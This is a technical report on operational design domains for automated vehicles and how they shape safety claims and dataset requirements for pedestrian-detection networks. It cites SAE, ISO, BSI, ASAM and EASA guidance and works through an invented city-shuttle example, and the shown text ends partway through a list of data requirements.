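# Operational design domains and the assurance of machine perception

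## What an operational design domain is and what a perception claim says about it

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the makers of an automated system intend it to work. The ODD of a driverless taxi might name a district of a city, a range of speeds, the hours of service and the heaviest rain in which the taxi may carry passengers. The makers' safety claims apply only to those conditions. This restriction matters most for machine perception, the software that recognises pedestrians, vehicles and signs in sensor data, because engineers build that software from examples and can vouch for it only in conditions that their examples cover.

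Definitions of an operational design domain (ODD) vary between fields. The car industry generally uses the one published by SAE International, a global association of engineers, in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) quotes this definition, in which an ODD consists of the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". The examples include limits of environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent.

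J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, starting at Level 0, which has none. At Levels 1 and 2, the system helps with steering, speed or both while a human drives and supervises. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task while it is switched on. In a one-page chart of the levels, SAE International (2021) wrote that features at Levels 3 and 4 "will not operate unless all required conditions are met". ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the technically equivalent international edition, contains an example of each. A Level 3 traffic-jam feature drives in dense traffic on a freeway with full access control. When the jam clears, conditions no longer satisfy the ODD, which is called an ODD exit, and a human has to take the wheel again. A Level 4 taxi picks up customers inside a geofence, a boundary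 on a map, and has to handle problems there without a human to fall back on.

Level 5 has little or no such limit. The 2026 edition of J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, briefly describes Level 5 as automated driving "under all conditions in which humans can drive", which presumably excludes conditions that would stop a human driver, such as a blizzard.

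Restricting the domain is practical because developers cannot examine every situation a vehicle might meet, but they can state which conditions they examined. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a study of low-speed automated vehicles that the engineering company and three partners carried out for the UK Department for Transport, notes that ordinary driver assistance, such as emergency braking, fails to respond in some foreseeable situations. This is tolerable because the driver remains responsible. From Level 3 upwards nobody has to watch the road, so each situation the developers did not examine becomes a risk that no one is watching for. The study judges that road layouts vary too much for "go-anywhere" approvals in the foreseeable future.

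J3016 only defines terms. SAE International states in the 2026 edition that J3016 is not a safety standard, so a company can declare an ODD that meets the definition without showing anything about how its vehicle behaves in that domain.

### The claim

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes an autonomous system as a chain of four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. Sensors capture the surroundings. The perception component turns the sensor data into objects, classes and positions, such as a cyclist twelve metres ahead and slightly to the left. Planning software predicts what will happen next and picks a course, and controllers carry it out. If the perception component misses the cyclist and no other sensor detects her, the planning software picks a course as if she were not there.

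Engineers train a neural network to recognise cyclists instead of writing rules for recognising them. They label a large number of images, the training data, and run a procedure that adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs match the labels. They then measure how often the finished network is right on a separate set of images, the test data, which they kept out of training. Abrecht and colleagues point out that there are far too many possible functions from images to labels for anyone to analyse exhaustively, so engineers cannot work out by inspection what a network will do in heavy rain, and their evidence has to come from testing it on images of heavy rain.

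A safety case brings such evidence together. It is a structured argument, with documents behind it, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. HORIBA MIRA recommended that manufacturers submit a report of the case to the regulator, and that it explain why the evidence is complete enough to bear the conclusion as well as listing the evidence. For learned components the company wanted numerical requirements, among them sensitivity, which is the share of real objects of a given kind that the component detects. The miss rate is the remainder: a sensitivity of 99.5% is a miss rate of 0.5%. A claim about a perception component can then take this form:

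> For conditions inside the ODD, the component misses safety-relevant objects at no more than a stated rate.

"Safety-relevant" ties the claim to harm, which not every perception error causes. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a road sign that requires drivers to stop but was not in the network's training data. If the network fails to recognise the sign, the vehicle may drive on, but if it confuses the sign with another that also means stop, the vehicle stops anyway. "Misses" should include errors that happened to do no damage. HORIBA MIRA's example is a pedestrian whom the vehicle fails to detect and who, by luck, does not step into its path. The company would record this as a near miss, partly because it reveals a flaw and partly because testers find flaws sooner if they do not have to wait for a collision.

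At the end of development, testers know what share of the objects in the test data the component missed. That share supports the claim only if three things are true.

The test data have to cover the operational design domain (ODD). If the ODD includes fog and the test set contains none, even a good test result doesn't measure performance in fog.

Performance on the test data has to carry over to operation. A test set that includes fog can still give misleading results, for instance if all its fog images come from one test track, with one camera and a few volunteers as pedestrians.

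The system also has to detect when it leaves the ODD. The claim covers only conditions inside the ODD, so it no longer applies if the vehicle drives into a snowstorm its makers excluded. Hodge and colleagues note that safety claims are conditional on the context, and that nobody can assume the guarantees hold outside the ODD.

None of these makes up for the lack of another. Excellent coverage does not help if the vehicle fails to detect snow, and a perfect snow detector does not help the network recognize a pedestrian in fog if it never learned to do so.

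### Sets, distributions and pixels

J3016 defines the ODD as a set. A condition is either in it or not, and the definition contains nothing about how often each condition occurs. A miss rate over the whole domain is an average, though, and an average needs weights. If $p(c)$ is the share of safety-relevant objects that the vehicle meets in condition $c$, and $m(c)$ is the component's miss rate in that condition, then the overall rate is

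$$R = \sum_c p(c)\,m(c).$$

Suppose a hypothetical component misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 2% at night, its ODD includes both, and its overall miss rate must not exceed 0.5%. On a route where a tenth of the pedestrians appear at night, the overall rate is 0.29% and the component passes. If half of them appear at night, the rate is 1.05% and it fails. The component and the set of conditions in its ODD are the same in both cases, but the proportion of pedestrians who appear at night is different.

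So the claim has two readings. It can mean that the average rate over the domain stays below the limit, which requires specifying the distribution used for the average and allows a component to perform badly in rare conditions. Or it can mean that the rate stays below the limit in every condition separately, in which case the component above fails on both routes. The second reading is stricter and much harder to demonstrate, because each condition needs enough test data of its own.

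Abrecht and colleagues at the automotive supplier Bosch speak of an operational design domain (ODD) distribution alongside the ODD. They explain why frequency alone is a poor guide to how much a situation matters. Safety engineers usually calculate risk by multiplying how often something happens (exposure) by how bad it is (severity). Standard training gives each example the same weight, so it accounts for exposure but not severity. A child running out between parked cars may appear in very few images but matter as much as thousands of uneventful ones. Developers can account for severity by giving dangerous cases more weight or adding more examples of them, but the data then no longer reflect how often things happen on the road.

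Conditions in the world are distinct from the data a sensor delivers. People write an ODD in terms of weather, road features and traffic, but the network receives pixels or a laser scanner's point cloud. Two different sensors on the same vehicle often share one ODD distribution but have different sensor data distributions. The sensor data can shift without any change in the world, as when a camera ages and its images degrade. A change in the ODD distribution, however, also shifts the sensor data, because the sensor data depend on the world. For example, when electric scooters arrive in a city, a detector whose training data contain none will generally label the riders as pedestrians, even though the camera works properly. Hodge and colleagues give a simpler case, in which a model learns from daytime images and then has to work at night. The brightness and contrast of the images change, but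 what counts as a pedestrian does not. Statisticians call this a covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between input and correct label stays the same.

A written ODD also cannot specify every image that a perception system might encounter. An engineer can write "moderate rain", but the number of possible images that fit that description is practically infinite. Abrecht and colleagues conclude that an ODD can only be a coarse description and should be used to guide data collection. To cover details that nobody wrote down, such as the glare on a particular kind of wet paving, they rely on recordings from many different real situations in preference to test tracks or synthetic images. This is reasonable, but it leaves part of the coverage to chance.

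### What the designers intended and what the vehicle meets

An ODD describes the conditions in which a vehicle is intended to operate, which may differ from those where an operator deploys it. The term target operational domain (TOD), slightly adapted from HORIBA MIRA's, refers to the real conditions at the deployment site, whether or not the ODD describes them. HORIBA MIRA gives the example of a roundabout with a radius of 3.8 metres. If the designers assumed wider roundabouts and the route contains this one, the TOD includes something the ODD leaves out, and somebody has to resolve the discrepancy. It is common and harmless for a broad ODD to include road layouts that a given route doesn't contain.

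The company added a third term, the current operating domain, for the vehicle's surroundings at a given instant. Ideally these lie inside both the ODD and the TOD, but there is always some risk that they will not, because of events that were unforeseen or thought impossible. HORIBA MIRA quotes a 2020 description by Waymo, the American robotaxi company, that shows how the terms work together in practice. Waymo's software will not plan a route outside the area Waymo has mapped and approved, which settles the geographical part of the ODD before the trip begins. Weather can't be settled in advance, so the vehicle has to detect a sudden snowstorm on the road and come to a safe stop until conditions improve.

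When HORIBA MIRA surveyed stakeholders, a significant minority objected that the extra term was unnecessary because an ODD could do the job alone. Some pointed out that J3016 already allows geographical restrictions, so a manufacturer could write an ODD for one route. Others worried about the economics and wanted to approve a vehicle once and deploy it anywhere. The company's answer rested largely on the cost of testing. If 20 parameters describe a scenario and each can take 10 values, a full test programme has 10<sup>20</sup> cases, and a narrower domain is one of the few ways to reduce that number. The company would not accept a vehicle in Milton Keynes on the strength of tests in Greenwich and Coventry. The objectors are right that an ODD can cover a single route, but even then the street can contain a feature that nobody put in the ODD.

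### The regions, and the holes in them

Hodge and colleagues draw a diagram of regions. The largest, W, is all the data the system could encounter in the real world. C, inside W, is the ODD, for which the developers have to provide assurance. M is the part of the ODD that the model has captured, which is always an approximation. At Level 5, in their account, C expands to equal W.

The zone between the edge of M and the edge of C belongs to the ODD, but the model does not adequately cover it because the training data for it were too few or wrong. There are also gaps inside M, labelled B in the diagram, which are caused by the structure of the model or the way its developers trained it.

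Suppose, for example, that a company builds a traffic sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside C, since the makers never intended the detector to read it. A rare European sign with only a handful of training images lies inside C but may well lie outside M. A third sign is the only one in a hole of type B, because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score, and the resulting model happens not to have learned that sign. The overall score can easily hide such a hole. If the sign makes up one in 2,000 of the signs in the test set, a detector that misses it every time loses only 0.05 percentage points.

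An input unlike the data on which a model was trained is called out-of-distribution (OOD). An input can be OOD while the vehicle is still inside its ODD, as with the rare European sign. The vehicle is where it should be, on a listed type of road and in weather its makers allowed for, so a check of the declared conditions would find nothing wrong. The sign is still unlike the model's training data. Hodge and colleagues therefore count it as OOD with respect to M but inside the ODD, and the Chinese sign as OOD with respect to the ODD itself.

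The reverse can also happen, although their sign examples do not include it. A street one block beyond a geofence may look exactly like the streets inside it, so the images resemble the training data even though the vehicle is outside its domain. A detector for strange images would raise no alarm there, but a satellite position would show that the vehicle was outside the geofence. Developers write the edge of C and can look it up, but the edge of M results from training, so they can find it only by testing the model on more data.

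## Writing the domain down

To write an ODD, developers choose its attributes, such as rain intensity or road type, and set the permitted values of each. They also state what they exclude and where the permitted values of one attribute depend on another, as when a vehicle may use motorways only in dry weather. An error in any of these decisions carries over into the safety claim.

### Choosing the attributes

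Developers can take the attributes from the hierarchy in BSI's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), a British Standards Institution specification that engineers know as PAS 1883. Its content fed into the international standard ISO 34503, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), whose first edition ISO still listed as current in June 2026. BSI's *PAS 1883:2025 Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025) then replaced the 2020 list. It is a guide to applying ISO 34503, and it adds attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users such as pedestrians and cyclists.

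The 2020 list and the international standard divide the world into the same three branches.

| Branch | What it contains | Sample sub-attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Things that stay in one place | Geofenced areas, school zones, road types, lane widths, road surface, junctions, tunnels, road works |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, light, airborne particles, radio and satellite links | Wind, rainfall, snowfall, fog, smoke, sun elevation, cloud cover, positioning signal |
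| Dynamic elements | Things that move, including the vehicle itself | Traffic density, types of road user, ambulances and police vehicles, the vehicle's own speed |

The boundaries between branches are unintuitive at first. ISO counts a bridge that opens for ships as scenery because its location never changes, and BSI counts a parked car as traffic. Rain is an environmental condition, but a wet road is scenery.

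An ODD that includes a high-level attribute in the hierarchy also includes everything below it, even items the document never mentions. An ODD that allows "rain" without qualification therefore allows a cloudburst. ISO gives the example of a system that can handle only light rain, whose makers must specify that limit in the ODD.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an American industry group, starts from the route in its *Best Practice for Describing an Operational Design Domain* (2020). Developers identify the road network, describe its fixed infrastructure, find the operational constraints within it and then write a narrative. The document's lexicon has seven categories: weather, road surface, roadway infrastructure, operational constraints, road users, non-static roadside objects and connectivity. Starting from the route suits an operator who knows which streets its vehicles will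 use. A carmaker who sells to the public knows less about where its cars will go, so a general hierarchy probably suits it better.

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024) objects that what the standards committees call an ODD taxonomy is really a taxonomy of the operational domain, meaning road environments in general. The objection is correct, since "T-junction" and "heavy rain" describe places and weather whether or not any vehicle can handle them. An ODD exists only once somebody marks which of these a particular system accepts. The shared vocabulary is still useful, because a city can describe its streets with the same list that a manufacturer uses for its vehicle.

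### Setting the values

ISO requires an objective measurement for every attribute. BSI offers bands for rainfall. Light rain is below 2.5 mm/h, moderate rain is 2.5 to 7.6 mm/h, heavy rain is 7.6 to 50 mm/h, violent rain is 50 to 100 mm/h, and a cloudburst is anything above 100 mm/h. Authors may choose other bands.

A rainfall rate alone is still ambiguous, because rain varies within seconds and over tens of metres. BSI therefore also requires authors to state the period and area over which they average. A roadside gauge averaging over a minute and a weather radar averaging over several square kilometres can give different figures for the same street, and the rain falling on the vehicle may be much heavier than either. Wind needs two numbers, an average over some minutes and a gust value, which is the peak of a three-second rolling average. A boundary can also include a duration. ISO suggests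 a limit of up to two minutes of heavy rain, which would let a vehicle drive through a short burst.

BSI judged snowfall rates hard to define and classified snow by how far a person can see: more than a kilometre in light snow, between half a kilometre and a kilometre in moderate snow, and less in heavy snow. It warns that visibility applies directly only to sensors that use visible light. BSI classes light above 2,000 lux as day, light below 1 lux as night, and anything between as low ambient light. Street lamps usually give a road several lux, so most city streets at midnight fall into the same class as dusk. Developers whose camera behaves differently in the two conditions have to define their own boundary between them.

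### Exclusions and dependencies

An ODD can take the form of a checklist, with a yes or no beside each attribute. Checklists are easy to fill in, but BSI points out that they can lose dependencies between attributes. If a system may use motorways only when it is not raining, a checklist has one row for motorways and another for rain, but no place to record the combination. A written version can add an exception for motorways in rainfall. ISO gives a dependency between speed and weather, with a limit of 70 km/h in the dry and 40 km/h in rain. Without a way to express this, the makers would have to either limit the system to 40 km/h in all weather or claim that it can drive at 70 km/h in rain.

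BSI printed one real ODD in both forms, from the Capri project's off-road trial at the Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. The vehicles could use shared space, where they mixed with pedestrians and cyclists, but no public roads. The written version allows wind up to 15 m/s, rain up to 10 mm/h, light and moderate snow, and both day and night. It does not give averaging periods for wind or rain, although the specification it illustrates requires both.

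The two versions also disagree. The checklist permits snow and standing water on the ground in "small depths only", which is too vague to check by measurement, while the written version permits both and sets no depth limit. The checklist rules out ice, flooding, potholes, ruts and loose surfaces, which the written version does not mention.

A second, invented example in the same document shows how easy it is to misstate a numerical limit. It limits curves to a "radius of curvature" of less than 1/500 m, which, taken literally, permits only bends with a radius under two millimetres. The intended limit was presumably a curvature of 1/500 per metre, which permits bends with a radius of 500 metres or more. A human reader will work this out, but a program that compares the ODD with a map will reject every curved road.

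### Conditions that nobody mentioned

The written ODD for the Capri vehicles does not mention potholes, so whether they could drive over them depends on how the reader interprets the omission. A **permissive** definition covers everything it does not exclude, which would put potholes inside the ODD. A **restrictive** definition covers only what it includes, so potholes would be outside.

ASAM, the Association for Standardization of Automation and Measuring Systems, develops data formats that carmakers and their suppliers share. The concept paper for its ODD format uses a blank document to show the difference between permissive and restrictive definitions. A blank permissive document implies that the vehicle can handle everything in the taxonomy, while a blank restrictive one implies that it can handle nothing. Permissive definitions suit wide domains because they are short, but a forgotten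 limit overstates what the vehicle can do. If the writer forgets to limit lane width, for example, the definition implies that the vehicle can drive in a lane 1.5 metres wide. ASAM recommends the restrictive form as the overall default, with explicit inclusions and exclusions inside it.

Both defaults are easy to apply to potholes, which appear in the taxonomy. A harder case is a condition the taxonomy has no word for, such as a delivery robot on a crossing. *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2021), from the British innovation agency Connected Places Catapult, argues that a restrictive definition clearly places such a condition outside the ODD. This fits J3016, since a system is unlikely to have been specifically designed for a feature its makers did not foresee. With a permissive definition, nobody can tell whether the robot is inside or outside the ODD.

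If the restrictive reading excluded everything unlisted, however, a vehicle would hardly ever be inside its domain, because streets always contain something that no list names. In practice, the rule has to apply only to the listed attributes. ASAM accepts that no taxonomy can be exhaustive and asks only that each ODD classify every attribute in its own taxonomy as in or out.

Defaults can also conflict. Under ISO's rule, everything inside a declared zone is part of the ODD unless the author excludes it, so a geofence is permissive within its boundary. If a restrictive ODD includes a geofenced district and never mentions tunnels, the restrictive default excludes a tunnel in that district, but the geofence rule includes it. The author has to state which rule takes precedence.

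The choice of default determines whether the makers' claim covers the delivery robot, but it does not protect the robot or anyone near it. A permissive definition extends the claim to a case that nobody tested. If the definition is restrictive, the claim stays true, but the vehicle still meets the robot and may not recognise that it has left its domain.

Changing a taxonomy can also change what existing ODDs cover. If a new version adds "electric scooter rider" as a type of road user, every older permissive ODD would include scooter riders without anyone having decided so. Connected Places Catapult proposes tying each ODD description to one version of the language, with a migration step that makes any change of meaning clear to the user.

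### A format that programs can read

ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 of its OpenODD format on 3 April 2025, and it was still the current version in April 2026. The standard is free to download. It defines a data model for ODDs and lets engineers store an ODD as a spreadsheet, as a structured text file or in the language they use to write driving scenarios, and convert between these forms. OpenODD can work with any taxonomy, so it complements the lists of attributes.

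A program can compare two domains written in such a format. In an example from the concept paper, a city expects automated vehicles to cope with dense traffic, cyclists, fog and snow. The vehicle's ODD covers traffic only up to medium density and excludes cyclists, fog and snow. A program can list these gaps, and ASAM concludes that the vehicle may not drive itself there. The vehicle's top speed of 50 km/h is no obstacle by itself, even though other traffic in the city reaches 60, because the vehicle only has to cope with faster traffic, not match it. A program that simply compared the two speeds would wrongly report a gap.

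The comparison needs sharp boundaries, and the concept paper requires every situation, including doubtful ones, to be classified as inside or outside the ODD. The paper also requires units. One of its sample definitions defines heavy rain as more than 5 mm/h with drops over a millimetre across, whereas the British bands start heavy rain at 7.6 mm/h. Two companies that both exclude "heavy rain" may therefore exclude different weather.

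Carmakers have begun to use the format. *Interoperability and cross‑domain collaboration take center stage at ASAM’s Technical Seminar 2026* (Iggulden, 2026) reports on a talk in Munich by Andreas Richter, an engineering manager at Volkswagen, about its use in the company's driverless vehicle programme. Richter said the industry originally wanted ODD definitions for scenario tests but now also needs them for approval and operation. He also said people in the industry still confuse the terms "ODD", "taxonomy" and "service area".

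### A published domain

*Operational Design Domains in Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) summarised the ODD of Drive Pilot, a Level 3 feature from Mercedes-Benz, as of April 2024. The driver could switch it on only in heavy traffic, at up to 60 km/h, on a German motorway with at least two lanes, visible lane markings and no tunnel. In heavy rain or a snowstorm, the car handed control back to the driver.

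This domain is narrow. It is limited to motorways, where pedestrians and cyclists are not allowed, and to low speeds, which shorten the distance the car needs to stop. An assessor can test the speed limit and the number of lanes as written, but would need the manufacturer's thresholds for "heavy traffic", "visible" and "heavy rain" to decide whether a given journey was inside the domain.

### The city shuttle

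This report uses an invented example from here on. A company runs a small shuttle through a city centre at up to 25 km/h, and a neural network detects pedestrians in images from the shuttle's camera. The detector's ODD has five attributes. The company writes it restrictively, so snow, fog, heavier rain and unlit streets are outside it.

| Attribute | Permitted values | How the company separates them |
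|---|---|---|
| Light | Day, dusk, lit night | Above 2,000 lux is day; below that, dusk lasts until the sun is 6° below the horizon, and lit night follows if the street lamps are on |
| Precipitation | Dry, light rain, moderate rain | No rain; below 2.5 mm/h; from 2.5 to 7.6 mm/h, averaged over one minute at a gauge on the route |
| Road | Straight, junction, crossing | A marked pedestrian crossing counts as a crossing even at a junction |
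| Occlusion | None, partial | Partial means that an object hides up to half of the person |
| Pedestrian type | Adult, child, wheelchair user, person pushing a bicycle | Annotators decide from the image; anyone pushing a bicycle goes in the last class |

One value from each attribute makes a cell, for example a child, partly hidden, at a crossing, at dusk, in light rain. There are

$$3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 \times 4 = 216$$

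cells. The count works only if every situation falls into exactly one cell, and for this reason the company needs a rule for crossings at junctions and for children who push bicycles. The ODD contains no dependencies, so all 216 combinations are permitted. If the company barred moderate rain on lit nights, 24 cells would drop out, one for each combination of road, occlusion and pedestrian type.

The definition looks tidy but has several faults, all of them common.

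The 7.6 mm/h limit is unjustified because the company took it from a weather classification, and nothing about its camera changes at that rate. The detector might fail at 5 mm/h or work well at 12. Until tests show how the miss rate rises with rain, the number is a placeholder. The occlusion limit is worse because it excludes from the claim some of the people the shuttle most needs to see, such as a child with 60% of her body behind a parked car.

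In the British taxonomy, day has sub-attributes for the elevation and position of the sun, but the company specifies neither. By the rule of the hierarchy, "day" then includes a low sun straight ahead, which can wash out a camera image. The claim covers that glare even if the company has no images of it.

"Child" is too broad to test as one class, because it includes toddlers less than a metre tall and teenagers the size of adults. If 2% of the children in the test images are toddlers, and the detector misses one in five of them but no other children, the miss rate for children is 0.4%, which looks low. Annotators also cannot see age in an image, so the category cannot be measured as written. A height limit would be easier to apply.

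The list of pedestrian types also omits people on electric scooters and people lying in the road. The restrictive default puts them outside the ODD, but this exclusion is hard to act on because the company cannot keep scooter riders out of the city centre the way it can keep the shuttle in the depot when it snows. If the detector fails to recognise such a person, it also cannot report that the shuttle has left its domain. An exclusion is useful only if the operator can avoid the condition or something on the vehicle can detect it.

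### The longer lists of Koopman and Fratrik

*How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events* (Koopman and Fratrik, 2019) lists factors that such definitions omit, covering the ODD, the objects and events a vehicle has to detect and respond to, its manoeuvres and its handling of faults. Koopman and Fratrik wanted to start a public master list so that companies would not leave known issues out of their tests, and they expected that no such list would ever be complete. Koopman's summary was that a geofence alone does not make validation tractable.

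Much of what Koopman and Fratrik add concerns people and their behaviour. They name people who cannot follow the usual rules or do not have to, such as children and people who are injured or drunk. Their road users include street festivals, funeral processions, farm animals and construction crews, and their other moving objects include spilled cargo and windblown objects. The events they list include civilians directing traffic, a passenger in distress, people crossing mid-block and people attacking the vehicle.

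*Defining the operating environment*, a University of York guidance page, summarises the ODD list. Other entries on the list concern information about the domain, such as how recent the available infrastructure data are. A definition can become wrong a month after the company writes it if the city moves a crossing. The list also includes the expected distribution of conditions, with rare but permitted ones such as toll booths and police stops. That distribution supplies the weights for an average miss rate.

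The lists give a quick check of the shuttle's description. A street festival would fill its route with people in costumes, and a police officer directing traffic is a pedestrian whose gestures matter. The company could add an attribute for posture, with the values upright, sitting and lying, but this would triple the number of cells to 648. Another attribute with three values, such as clothing, would bring it to 1,944. Each addition makes the description more complete but spreads the same number of test images over more cells, so the company has to decide which differences are likely to affect the detector. It can exclude some conditions by rule, for instance by suspending the service during festivals. For the rest, it needs evidence from images.

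## Turning the domain into requirements on data

The shuttle's ODD permits moderate rain, measured at a gauge on the route. But the network receives only an image, in which rain may appear as streaks, lower contrast, headlamps reflected in wet paving, or drops on the glass in front of the lens. The drops also depend on the wind, the shuttle's speed and when the glass was last cleaned.

When the rain stops, the gauge soon reads zero and the shuttle is in dry weather under its ODD, but the camera glass stays wet for several minutes. A company that collects its dry-weather images only on sunny days will have none taken through wet glass. The ODD gives it no reason to collect them, because the ODD describes the weather but not the condition of the camera.

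### From the vehicle to the network

In established practice, aviation engineers write down the conditions in which an aircraft has to work, called the operational domain, and allocate a share of them to each subsystem along with its other requirements. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) extends this practice to learned components and uses "ODD" for the share that each layer of the system receives. According to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) similarly uses "operational domain" for the aircraft or system and "ODD" for the "AI/ML constituent". A carmaker's ODD is therefore closer to aviation's operational domain.

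A constituent is the learned model together with the processing immediately before and after it. In the shuttle, it would consist of the code that resizes and brightens each camera image, the network, and the code that merges duplicate detections of the same person.

Kaakai and colleagues sort a domain's parameters into environmental, operational and system-health groups. For optical sensors, the environmental group includes brightness, contrast and blur, and the health group covers ageing and failed sensors. Sorting the shuttle's conditions this way shows how much its ODD leaves unspecified.

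| Condition in the shuttle's ODD | What varies in the network's input |
|---|---|
| Moderate rain | Drops or a film of water on the glass, streaks, contrast, reflections |
| Lit night | Exposure time, motion blur, sensor noise, colour of the street lamps |
| Partial occlusion | Which part of the body shows, and how many pixels it fills |
| No corresponding condition | Dirt on the glass, an ageing sensor, a camera knocked out of position |

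For this step, EASA's objective DA-03 requires applicants to define the parameters of the constituent's ODD and trace them, where applicable, to parameters of the operational domain. Dirt on the glass has no corresponding parameter in the operational domain, so the company has to decide whether to add it to the shuttle's ODD or keep the glass clean.

A model can receive a smaller share of the ODD than the constituent it belongs to. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a learned function for take-off, whose constituent has to work at altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above and at speeds up to Mach 0.4. The engineers have too few records of take-offs below sea level to train on, so they restrict the model to sea level and above. The rest of the constituent then has to recognise a take-off from a lower airport and pass it to another function. If the shuttle company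 could not find enough wheelchair users to film on wet nights, it would likewise have to add a second means of detection or take wet nights out of the ODD.

### Sorting the data

Once the engineers have defined a domain for the model, they can sort data by where it falls relative to that domain. The categories below come from Kaakai and colleagues, and the examples apply them to the shuttle.

| Category | Meaning | Shuttle example |
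|---|---|---|
| Nominal | In the interior of the domain, and correct | An adult in full view on a dry afternoon |
| Edge case | On the boundary, with one parameter at its limit | Rain at exactly 7.6 mm/h |
| Corner case | Where the limits of several parameters meet | Rain at 7.6 mm/h and a person exactly half hidden |
| Outlier | Outside the domain | A snowy street |
| Inlier | Apparently inside, because of an error in handling the data | Rain of 0.5 inches per hour, filed as 0.5 mm/h |
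| Novelty | Inside by the listed parameters, but outside if the list were complete | Low sun straight into the lens |

The paper's formal definition of a corner case requires only one parameter to be at its limit, which would make every edge case a corner case. The paper's examples all have two parameters at their limits, and the table follows the examples.

Edge cases and feasible corner cases belong to the domain, so the model has to handle them correctly and the test set needs some of each. Outliers, inliers and novelty data should stay out of the training set. Engineers can remove outliers by checking each record against the domain's limits, but this check does not catch inliers or novelty data.

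Half an inch of rain per hour is 12.7 mm/h, well outside the shuttle's ODD. If somebody reads the figure as 0.5 mm/h, the image goes into the training set labelled as light rain and passes every later check on rainfall. Kaakai and colleagues describe a record from 20,000 feet that a scaling error changes to 2,000 feet. A model trained on it may give an aircraft that has just taken off a control setting meant for 20,000 feet. They suggest comparing dissimilar or independent inputs, which for the shuttle could mean checking the gauge against a weather radar.

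Novelty data arise when the list of parameters is too short. The take-off domain has only altitude and airspeed, so a record from unusually warm air looks normal even though the model's response to it is wrong. Kaakai and colleagues argue that monitoring in operation may never detect such data, because engineers who could detect the relevant feature would already have made it a parameter. A monitor can sometimes catch the effect if the model's output goes out of range. Otherwise, engineers have to fix the problem earlier, while they are choosing parameters. If the shuttle company adds the sun's position to its description of daylight, it can collect images taken in low sun or exclude low sun from the domain.

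### What the guidance requires of a dataset

For road vehicles, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800:2024, on safety and artificial intelligence. Its dataset properties include completeness, representativeness, accuracy, independence and traceability. Completeness is how fully the data covers the relevant values and combinations in the ODD, and representativeness is how closely the frequency of conditions in the data matches their frequency in operation. Independence matters chiefly between training and test data. If frames from one recording end up in both, the test partly measures how well the network has memorized that recording.

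A project still has to attach numbers to these properties. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm describe existing standards as high-level guidance. They propose turning each property into a measurable constraint and tracing it from a safety requirement to the evidence that the dataset meets it.

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), the University of York's method for machine learning in safety cases, sets out a similar chain. Developers derive safety requirements for the learned component from those for the whole system, then write data requirements for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Images from a country with different road markings would fail on relevance, and loosely drawn boxes around pedestrians would fail on accuracy. The developers also justify the data requirements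 in writing, so an assessor can question the reasoning as well as the dataset. AMLAS keeps the data for final verification separate from the data developers use for training and their own tests.

Completeness and representativeness conflict. A half-hidden wheelchair user at a junction, at dusk in moderate rain, might appear on the shuttle's route once in several years. A complete test set has to contain several such images, though a perfectly representative set of ordinary size would contain none. The company can collect the complete set and then correct for its excess of rare cases by weighting the miss rate in each cell by how often that cell occurs in service.

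EASA's objectives for aviation follow the order of development. Under DA-04, applicants write quality requirements for the training, testing and verification data. Under DM-08, they carry out a verification step to "confirm the appropriateness of the defined ODD and of the data sets". An applicant who finds conditions in the recordings that the ODD omits should therefore reconsider the ODD. LM-12 concerns the stability of the trained model across the constituent's whole ODD. Under LM-16, the applicant confirms that verification of the trained model is complete.

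None of these objectives is binding. They come from Issue 02 of a concept paper that EASA said was not yet definitive or detailed guidance, although the agency may refer to it in certification projects. EASA has since moved towards formal rules, with a notice of proposed amendment of 10 November 2025 and a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, dated 3 June 2026 (EASA, 2026). In the notice, EASA proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Comments on Issue 03 closed on 12 August, and EASA (2026) described it as the last concept paper in its current AI roadmap.

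Bailey reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) that a second notice, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to the regulations of particular aviation domains. The September conference paper does not list a second notice, so as of that month the framework still consisted of proposals. The numbering of objectives is also changing, and DM-08 corresponds to two objectives in the proposed Issue 03, SURK-DA-12 and SU-DA-13. A safety case that cites an objective by number should therefore also give the issue.

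### Three requirements for the shuttle

The shuttle company could begin with the cells of its ODD.

> For each of the 216 cells, the test set contains at least 20 different people.

A program can verify this by counting. It takes light and rainfall from the recording logs and the other attributes from the annotators' labels. It should count people rather than images, because 20 consecutive frames of one pedestrian add little information to the first. Annotators cannot always recognise the same person on another day, so the company needs a rule, such as counting each volunteer once per cell and each passer-by once per day.

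Twenty people per cell are enough to expose a gross failure, since a detector that misses half the people in a cell has about one chance in a million of finding all 20. But a detector that misses a tenth of them still has a 12% chance of finding all 20, so demonstrating a low miss rate in any single cell requires more people.

The next requirement concerns the glass in front of the lens.

> The test images for dry weather, light rain and moderate rain each include clear glass, scattered drops and a film of water, recorded through the shuttle's own camera housing.

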